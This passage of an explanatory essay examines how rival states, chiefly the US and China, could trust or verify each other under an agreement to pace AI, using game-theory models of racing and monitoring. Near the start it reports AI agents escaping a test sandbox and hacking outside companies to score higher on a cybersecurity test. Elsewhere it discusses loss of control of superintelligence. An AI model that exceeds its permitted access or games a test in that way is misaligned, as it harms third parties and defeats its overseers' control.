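# Trust and mutual guarantees between rival states in an international agreement to restrict AI

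## What it means for rival states to guarantee restraint in AI

An international agreement to restrict AI would commit states to stop or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. No such binding agreement exists as of December 2026. Proposals centre on the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models.

If the United States and China both promised to stop training models stronger than the ones they have, neither could check that the other had kept its promise. Neither can see inside the other's data centres, and from the outside, a data centre training a new model can look much like one answering customers' questions. Each government would have to decide how far to rely on the other's promise, knowing that if it alone stopped, it would fall behind in a technology that both treat as vital to economic and military power. Each would also know that the other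 faced the same choice, so even a government that wanted to stop would have a reason to continue.

### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A developer makes such a model in a training run, which uses weeks or months of computation to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to fit large amounts of data. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. Training and inference both use compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI, and many chips can be used for either. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best human experts at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built it, and the most far-reaching proposals aim to stop anyone from building it until people know how to control it.

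A prohibition is a binding ban on developing AI beyond a stated capability or scale. A pause is a prohibition with an end date or a condition for restarting. "Pacing", the word that dominated the debate in the second half of 2026, is looser. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls the term vague and proposes a definition under which policymakers would name the automated research activities that carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute to safety research or to wider use of existing models. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. This kind of pacing is probably harder to check than a ban, because an inspector would have to judge how fast permitted work is moving as well as whether forbidden work is happening.

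Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is complying, and monitoring is the gathering part. A guarantee is anything that makes a promise of restraint safer to rely on, such as inspection, a credible response to a breach, a promise about the other side's security, or a technical lock that prevents chips from being used for forbidden work. A credible commitment is a promise that the state will still have reason to keep when the time comes. Sincerity does not make a commitment credible, because a government can fully intend to keep a treaty when it signs and have strong reasons to break it three years later.

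### Why the question is live

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society "may need the option to buy time", but each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

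The signatories' only request was that the US government back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the means to slow down but did not call for a slowdown now, and they named no other country. The number of names grew from 1,171 on an early version of the page to 1,324 a few days later, according to the software developer Simon Willison, and to nearly 1,400 by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer (2026) in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

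The statement offers little evidence for its premises. IFP examined them and found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but found the size of the danger and the value of pacing as a remedy much harder to measure. But many people outside the companies also want a slower pace. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast.

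Governments can already restrain AI companies within their borders. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar. No authority can restrain the US and Chinese governments in the same way, so they have to make their promises reliable themselves or through arrangements they both accept.

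Amodei took up the international part in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

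He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In a follow-up essay two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated the third step as coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His proposal is therefore well short of a prohibition, but it faces the same problem of how two rivals can rely on each other.

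In the September essay, Amodei also wrote that American companies' slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. Shultz (2026) quotes and criticises this passage in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Amodei argued that beyond that point, Chinese projects would pull ahead and could allow China to dominate democracies militarily. If American companies are nine months ahead, for example, they can delay by at most nine months without losing first place, and any further delay depends on China holding back too.

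The value of a Chinese guarantee depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the work needs many years. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the American lead is much shorter than that, so an agreement with China is probably necessary.

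Amodei's plan also shows how hard it is to seek an agreement and an advantage at the same time. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. An American official may see this as a precaution, but China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington is seeking "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe and provoke a response. A critic quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults Amodei for ignoring the concept.

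A state may respond to a rival's lead in AI with confrontation rather than more AI development. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warns that to Chinese leaders an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window". He cites a 2025 analysis suggesting that Beijing might move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt the American AI effort, if it thought US companies were about to reach human-level AI. Any advantage that Washington keeps as insurance against Chinese cheating can give Beijing a reason to doubt the agreement. IFP recommends both tightening chip controls to extend the American lead and holding talks with China to prepare verification measures.

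### Three beliefs that go by the name of trust

Trust between states here means one state's belief that another prefers mutual restraint and will keep to it. People who argue about whether Washington can trust Beijing often have different parts of that belief in mind: what the rival wants, what it is doing now, or what it will do once its circumstances have changed.

Washington would like to know whether Beijing wants both sides to hold back, or only the United States while China catches up. Beijing has the same question about Washington. Public statements are weak evidence. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", but Leicht and Singer read this as a product of the current rivalry that could change if Chinese companies found signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that Chinese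 technology and policy circles outside the ministries, much like Americans, have been sceptical of a slowdown but have not rejected it outright.

It is also hard to infer a party's intentions from its conduct, because a party that would welcome general restraint may race anyway. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to overtake his own specialist skill within a year and mourns the loss. He keeps working because, if he held up training, "other companies' models would develop all the same". An observer who saw only his output would take him for an enthusiast. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a related reason for signing the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. He said it helps create "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed, which means that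 everyone knows this and knows that the others know it. Without common knowledge, parties who privately favour restraint can stay in a race.

A signal that requires sacrifice can partly substitute for this belief. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, in part to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate. A government bent on winning would be unlikely to give up months of its lead, so a pause would give Beijing evidence of American intentions that a speech could not. But Lifland would also have the United States resume if Beijing proved determined to race, and the easier a pause is to reverse, the weaker that evidence is.

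The other course is to change what the rival prefers. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to secure a mutual one. If the threat worked, Washington would need to know only what Beijing would choose when faced with losing trade, not what it would choose freely. But the threat would have to be believable, and cutting trade hurts both sides.

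**What the rival is doing now.** Verification is the natural substitute here, because compliance leaves physical and digital traces that motives do not. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that an inspector might one day test:

- a given set of chips is doing only inference and no training;
- the model running on those chips is a particular one that has passed agreed safety tests;
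- a training run is using the agreed code and data.

The aim is to let a rival check narrow claims like these without seeing the model's weights, the training data or other secrets. Amodo is confident that this can work, but its view should be treated with some caution because it is an engineering firm that builds such tools. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

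Even good instruments leave two gaps. First, they show only what happens at the sites they cover, and a state that meant to cheat would have good reason to do so elsewhere. Second, their value to each state depends on whether it trusts whoever does the checking. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. An evaluator whom an American company admits and American officials approve may satisfy the American public, but Beijing could rely on the evaluator's report only as far as it trusted the evaluator.

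A state that prefers restraint and complies fully may still defect later if its incentives change. A new leader may take office, researchers may find a way to build the forbidden model cheaply, or a military crisis may make the missing capability look indispensable. Inspections cannot detect a decision that nobody has made yet, so the guarantees that can substitute for trust in a rival's future restraint work by influencing that decision. A credible response to a breach lowers the gain from breaking out of the agreement, and a technical lock makes breaking out slower and easier to see. A security promise can remove some of the fear that would push a state to defect in a crisis.

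A threat to punish a breach raises the same problem, because it is also a promise about the future. It deters a rival only if the rival believes the punishing state will still want to carry it out. If punishment means a trade war in an election year, the rival may reasonably doubt that. Locks on chips have a different weakness, because a government that keeps the chips in its own buildings may find a way to bypass the locks.

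One of the three beliefs can be true when another is false, so a guarantee that replaces one may do nothing to support the others. For example, a state that wants to win may comply for years while it waits for an opening. Conversely, a state that sincerely wants restraint may cheat because it suspects that its rival already has. Amodo quotes Ronald Reagan's "Trust, but verify", which doesn't distinguish between these beliefs. Verification can replace trust that the other side is complying now, but it doesn't settle what that side wants or what it will do later. Still, a long record of clean inspections is evidence, though not proof, that the inspected state likes the arrangement.

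### Three positions on whether trust must come first

People who disagree about an AI agreement often disagree about which of these beliefs it needs. One view is that trust must come first, because a state that expects hostility will see every inspection plan as espionage and every limit as containment. In the 2026 debate, the Chinese commentators whom Stan cites came closest to this view. One, the technology analyst Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei calls for restrictions to slow China down while admitting that pacing would need its cooperation. Others hold that verification and penalties can replace trust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes making cheating detectable and penalising it enough that states do better by complying. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international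 nuclear inspections, which diplomats designed "for rivals as well as friends". A third view is that no agreement with this particular rival can be relied on, whatever its terms. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank, argues that China gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up, and likens this to German conduct under the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct in nuclear arms control. Chinese officials who see American proposals as a cover for hegemony could make the same argument about the United States.

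## Game theory: how much confidence mutual restraint requires

Whether inspections and penalties can replace trust depends partly on what a state would gain by breaking an agreement while its rival kept to it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work this out. In the simplest models, two states each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other has decided. Each combination of choices gives each state a payoff, a number for how much it likes the result. There are four:

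- R, when both states hold back;
- T, for a state that races while the other holds back;
- P, when both race;
- S, for a state that holds back while the other races.

### Two games with the same choices

In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the highest payoff, followed by R, P and S. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, illustrates the game with two states deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building costs 1, and a state that builds alone can take 2 from its rival. If both build, each spends 1 and neither can take anything. The table lists A's payoff first.

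| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B refrains, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 2 by refraining. Building is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both build and each gets −1, when each could have had 0 if both had refrained. A promise doesn't help, because a state that fully believed its rival's promise to refrain would still do better by building.

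In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, the highest payoff is R, the payoff for mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence has this form. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their table gives 2 to the state that holds back and 0 to the state that races. This seems to be a slip, since holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma. They also write that if one player defects, the other does better to defect as well, which is true only if the two payoffs are swapped, with 2 for the state that races and 0 for the state that holds back.

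| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable, meaning neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. If A expects B to hold back, A gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. A promise can therefore work without enforcement, because a state that expects its rival to believe the promise has no reason to break it.

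Still, a state that had already decided to race out of fear would make the same promise, because it would get a payoff of 2 rather than 1 if its rival held back. The promise therefore doesn't prove that a state will hold back, and it helps only if the rival is already confident enough in the state making it.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose A thinks that B will hold back with probability p. Holding back then gives A an average payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and racing gives it pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is better when

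p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

In a trust dilemma, this means that p must be higher than a threshold:

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

R − T is what A loses by racing against a state that would have held back. P − S is what A loses by holding back against a state that races. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the threshold is 1/(8 + 1), or about 11%, so A would hold back even if it thought there was an 85% chance that B would race.

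In a prisoner's dilemma, R − T is negative, so no level of confidence is high enough.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". They argue that the threshold falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, but it also depends on how bad betrayal is. In their example, betrayal is only slightly worse than mutual racing. If the payoff from being betrayed, S, were −50 instead, because the betrayed state expected to live under its rival's domination, the threshold would be 51/59, or about 86%, even with the same gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing.

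Another example in the same paper implies an even higher threshold. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, an outcome it considers just as bad. Katzke and Futerman say that a government concerned only with its survival would build it. On these numbers, that government would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

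In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate if they gain more from mutual restraint, lose less from being exploited, gain less from exploiting the other side, or lose more from mutual competition. Each of these changes lowers the threshold. States are also more likely to cooperate if each expects the other to, which raises p. The next table starts from the case where S is −50 and shows what two kinds of guarantee could do.

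| Guarantee | Change in payoff | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86% |
| A heavy penalty for breaching alone | T falls from 2 to −20 | 63% |
| Protection for the betrayed state | S rises from −50 to −10 | 58% |
| Both | Both changes | 27% |

A state could protect itself against betrayal by keeping a reserve of chips and staff that lets it restart its own AI work quickly, or a nuclear deterrent that the rival's new AI cannot defeat. These guarantees reduce the harm to a government that misjudges its rival, so each government can take the risk of restraint with less trust in the other.

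A penalty can also turn one game into the other, so the game two states are in depends partly on the agreement they write. In the nuclear example, a penalty of 3 for building alone would cut T from 1 to −2, making the game a trust dilemma with a threshold of one third.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the order of the payoffs when survival is at stake. They rely on verification, which in their account raises confidence without changing the payoffs. I expect it would also change the payoffs, because a state that learns of a breach early can resume its own work and so loses less.

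### Whether the AI race is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman start from what advocates of a race believe: that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want to survive. They then argue that on these assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous even for the state in front:

1. A nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished.
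2. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power would be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it, and the very rapid progress needed for such an advantage would make control harder.
3. The few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow their own country's democracy.

If all this is right, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. But Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and it is the most disputed of the dangers. The rivals face a trust dilemma only if the dangers are large enough to outweigh the prize and both governments believe that they are.

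*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* calculates how likely loss of control must be for the race to be a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, D the damage if the winner loses control, and q the probability of that happening. Mutual restraint is worth 0, and racing alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, so the race is a trust dilemma when q is greater than W/(W + D). If D is 9 times as large as W, the threshold is 10%, and if D is 99 times as large, it is 1%. The post replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". That is true only if D is no larger than W.

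Even above the crossover, a state may need a lot of confidence to hold back. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good and that two racing states have equal chances. With those payoffs, the threshold is (1 − q)W/(qD). The table shows the threshold when D is 9 times W.

| Probability of losing control | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
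| 30% | 26% |

The post is right that fear of losing the race cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear can still stop states from cooperating. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the 44% in the table rises to 62%.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar result. It models two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. A country that accelerates is more likely to get there first, but if either accelerates, both bear a cost from accidents, misuse or conflict. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating against a cautious rival exceeds that cost. Otherwise it is a coordination game, which here means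 a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, the minimum confidence each country needs that the other will hold back is the gain divided by the cost. If the cost is twice the gain, each must be 50% sure of the other, and if it is ten times the gain, 10% is enough. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that build up over time to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

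Expert opinion does not settle whether the danger is large enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction is often around 5%, and reports that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. With a 5% risk, the LessWrong post's payoffs give a prisoner's dilemma if D is 9 times W. If D is 99 times W, they give a trust dilemma in which 19% confidence is enough. So two people who agree on the probability of extinction can disagree about which game applies if they differ on how bad extinction would be compared with defeat.

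The evidence that both governments believe in the danger is weaker. The LessWrong post relies mostly on the heads of AI companies, such as Amodei and Elon Musk, who have put the risk at 10% or more, but they would not be the ones signing a treaty. It also cites Xi Jinping's remarks on loss of control, which it describes as hard to interpret. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. They quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. They do not think China is clearly racing to superintelligence, though it might start if it believed the United States was.

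Leaders may also value winning for personal reasons. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that a ruler might expect superintelligence to let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. For such a ruler, W would be much larger than for one who considered only the national interest.

The size of S is also in dispute. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Even a near-perfect missile defence would not stop a rival from smuggling small nuclear devices into the country. If he is right, a betrayed nuclear power could still protect its most vital interests, and a breach would gain the other side less. Both effects lower the threshold. But his argument would also remove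 part of Katzke and Futerman's reason for thinking that a race would lead to war, because they assume a decisive military advantage. In the same volume, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. Fearon's argument can therefore lower the threshold only for leaders who accept it.

### When power will shift later

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that because war is costly, there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may not reach it is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can offer its rival good terms today, but later it will be able to demand better terms for itself, and no higher authority can hold it to the original deal. The rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

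A freeze on AI could fail in the same way. Suppose that AI offers two states benefits worth 100 in total and that a race would waste 10 of them. The leader expects to get 70% of the remaining 90, or 63. A freeze would save the wasted 10, so some ways of sharing the benefits would leave both states better off than racing. But if the follower catches up in chips and engineers during the freeze, a later race would be even. The follower could then insist on at least half of 90, or 45, leaving the leader no more than 55, so the leader does better to race now. If a race would waste 30 instead, the leader expects only 49 from racing now and could keep up to 65 later, so the freeze can last. The fear of a race can therefore sustain a freeze, but only if the race would waste enough relative to the shift in power.

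A leading state that agrees to a freeze may lose its lead if the agreement stops new models while the follower builds more data centres. The leader will want to keep its other advantages, as Amodei proposes when he calls for both pacing and export controls.

A follower that agrees to stay second has the opposite worry, that the leader could resume work at any time, from a better starting point and with more chips. The leader would have to keep its promise not to use that advantage even when the advantage was greatest, and by then the follower might be unable to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how much time the follower would have. Export controls would add to this worry.

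Roussel and colleagues show how these positions affect each side's willingness to pause. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and each state compares the cost of catastrophe with the value of winning safely. Take the case where the winner gains everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two equal states, the formulas in their appendix give three ranges:

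- If catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in a trust dilemma.
- Above about 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

The outcome changes if one state has a clear lead, say an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader would then pause even against a racing rival once catastrophe was about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The follower would join the pause only once catastrophe was about 3.6 times as bad. Between those thresholds, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

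The model probably overstates the leader's willingness to pause, because "pausing" in it means developing superintelligence safely, and one state, usually the leader, still wins. A prohibition would remove that win, so a real leader would need more persuading. The model does support efforts to narrow the gap between winner and loser. If the winner's advantage shrinks by 30%, equal states need only half as much fear of catastrophe for a mutual pause to become stable.

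The commitment problem can also get worse as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. Until it does, the countries collect returns from ordinary AI progress. If those returns are better under slower development, they can keep both countries cautious even when the final prize outweighs the shared danger. But the more likely AGI is to arrive in the next round, the less those returns count. Two governments could keep an agreement for years and then both find, near the end, that keeping it is no longer in their interest.

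Negotiators can reduce the problem by making the shift in power smaller or slower. They could cap both sides' stocks of chips as well as their models, settle the terms of a restart in advance, or give the follower a share of AI's benefits that it would lose by leaving. A government can still renounce any of these terms but would gain less by doing so.

### Concessions that a cheat would not make

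If a government's promises prove little, its rival has to judge it by its concessions. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd calls a concession a costly signal when a state that wants mutual restraint would be willing to make it, but a state that plans to exploit the other side would lose too much by making it. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew Soviet forces from Afghanistan and announced large one-sided troop cuts, which a government planning to attack Western Europe would have been unlikely to do.

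A state can make a large concession without showing that it is honest. Suppose that an honest state has the trust dilemma's payoffs, and that a cheat has the same payoffs except that it gets 12 for racing alone. If its rival comes to trust it, the honest state's payoff rises from 1 to 10, a gain of 9, while the cheat's rises from 1 to 12, a gain of 11. The cheat would therefore accept a larger loss to win that trust than the honest state would. A concession is a useful signal only if the cheat would lose more by making it, and the surest way to ensure this is to give up the means of cheating.

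By that standard, some steps that governments might offer on AI are much more informative than others:

- **Speeches, summit declarations and published safety research.** A cheat could offer all of these, since none of them slows a secret project.
- **An open halt to the largest training run.** Lifland's proposed pause would be a signal of this kind. Besides being reversible, it would cost a state with a hidden second project less.
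- **A full register of advanced chips, with inspectors free to visit any site.** An honest state loses some secrecy. A cheat has to hide chips and risk discovery.
- **Moving chips to jointly monitored sites, or fitting locks that are hard to remove.** This makes a breakout slower even if the government later changes its mind.

Some real concessions are ambiguous. Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, including by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently tried to race. Beijing could equally see the sales as a way to earn money for an American company or to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

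A concession can also be too large. An honest state that gave up its whole lead to prove its intentions would be ruined if it had misjudged its rival. Intrusive inspection can expose military secrets, a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman blame for the rarity of arms control. Kydd proposes starting with steps small enough for an honest state to risk but large enough that a state planning to cheat would not take them, then building on them. This takes time, so if superintelligence is only a year or two away, governments may have to start with concessions they would normally make much later.

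### Telling defence from offence

Jervis thought states could also learn about each other's intentions from the weapons they choose. He asked whether an observer can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and whether attacking is easier than defending. If the two kinds of weapon look different, a state that wants only security can buy defensive ones, and its rivals can see that it has. The most dangerous case is when they look the same and the attacker has the advantage, because each state then has to arm to be safe, and nobody can tell whether it is arming for defence or conquest.

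Someone who expects the first superintelligence to be decisive should probably put AI in this dangerous category, because the attacker's advantage would be enormous and the same data centre can serve a hospital, an army or a secret training run. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are closely mixed and often identical. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that others could check.

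Katzke and Futerman agree that this rules out arms control for AI in general, but they think superintelligence is different. With current methods, building it would take the largest data centres, which satellites can detect. No economy depends on superintelligence yet, so a ban would not require inspections of ordinary businesses. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far less compute. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

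The argument also has a gap today. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks signs visible from outside are unlikely alone to show whether a state is using its computing power for authorised work. So the case for treating superintelligence as distinguishable depends on inspections or technical checks inside the buildings.

### When states cannot read each other's beliefs

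The calculations above are easiest to apply if each government knows how the other sees the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the risks in the same way, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. But beliefs about AI risk are hard to observe, and governments have reasons to misstate them. A government may exaggerate its fear to get its rival to stop, or hide real fear to get better terms.

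Doubts about a rival's beliefs also add to doubts about its preferences. Suppose the threshold is 86%, as in the earlier case, and Washington is 95% sure that Beijing prefers mutual restraint. Even if Beijing does, it will hold back only if it is confident enough in Washington, and Washington puts the chance of that at 90%. The chance that Beijing holds back is then 95% of 90%, or 85.5%. This is just below the threshold, so Washington races even though it wants restraint and is almost certain that Beijing does too.

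In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that governments convinced enough of AI's power to take the danger seriously would also believe that a few months' delay could leave them permanently behind. He argues that "breakout" from an agreement would be too easy and too tempting. On this view, the same belief that lowers the value of racing also makes being betrayed worse, so knowing more about a rival's beliefs might not be reassuring.

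Katzke and Futerman reply that each side needs to know only that the other is rational, since a rational state has no reason to leave an agreement that serves it. I don't find this convincing, because in a trust dilemma a rational state will race if it expects its rival to. Abraham and colleagues put more weight on building common knowledge of the risks and on ways for each country to show it is keeping its commitments. Shared investigations of AI accidents might help build that common knowledge.

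The most practical reply is to stop relying on beliefs about what the other side will do. *If you can't trust then verify* cites decades of nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow to argue that enemies can make a deal if they design it from the start assuming that neither trusts the other. But verification answers Aschenbrenner's argument only if it reveals a breach in time to act on it.

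## Game theory: detecting a secret breach in time to answer it

A state that learns of a breach can respond only during the response window, the period when it can still stop its rival from gaining a decisive position. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan works out how long the window might be, how much monitoring it would take to deter a breach within it, and whether two rivals would agree to pay for that much monitoring.

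### How long a paused leader stays ahead

In Gan's scenario, a leader and a follower six months behind it agree to a 36-month pause just after the leader's AI becomes able to do the work of machine learning engineers. Both stop improving their models but continue safety research and keep adding chips. The main risk is that the follower secretly resumes improving its models while the leader waits.

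The follower would take 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader's discoveries, which economists call diffusion. Once the leader stops, the follower has progressively less to learn from it, so the last part of the gap takes the longest to close. Let u be the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, catching up takes (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u times as long as the original lead. If 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion at that point, u is 4 and the multiplier is about 2.

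Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project, and inferred from them that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own work. In the main example, the restart time is zero, so the window starts at 12 months. The follower also has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats.

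### Enough monitoring to deter, at a price both will pay

The payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 to each state and control over advanced AI is worth another 4. The states share control equally unless one breaks out alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each state, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the state that breaks out. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

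| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both states race. Monitoring adds these steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, they race.
2. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring. Each then decides whether to comply or secretly advance, without seeing the other's choice.
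3. If one state cheats, monitoring may or may not produce proof within the response window.
4. If proof arrives in time, the other state can restart, and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. If it doesn't, the cheat gets 3.2 and the other state gets 0.6.

Let q be the chance that proof arrives in time. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q).

This means that q must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

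Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings per month that it would produce against a state that was cheating. Findings arrive at random, so the chance of at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w, which is 0.0319 findings a month when w is 12. The average wait for a finding would then be about 31 months, but the 32% chance of one within 12 months would be enough to remove the gain from cheating.

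The second bound comes from cost. Each state pays 27m, and an agreement gains it 1.5 compared with racing, so it will accept no more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement therefore needs

0.383/w ≤ m ≤ 0.0556.

At the start of the pause, there is a gap between the two bounds. It closes when the window shrinks to 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, the burden of monitoring strong enough to deter cheating outweighs the agreement's benefits.

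### Deterring a breach and stopping it from succeeding

Monitoring at the 32% threshold makes cheating a poor bet, but it does not protect a state whose rival cheats anyway, because the cheating would still succeed 68% of the time.

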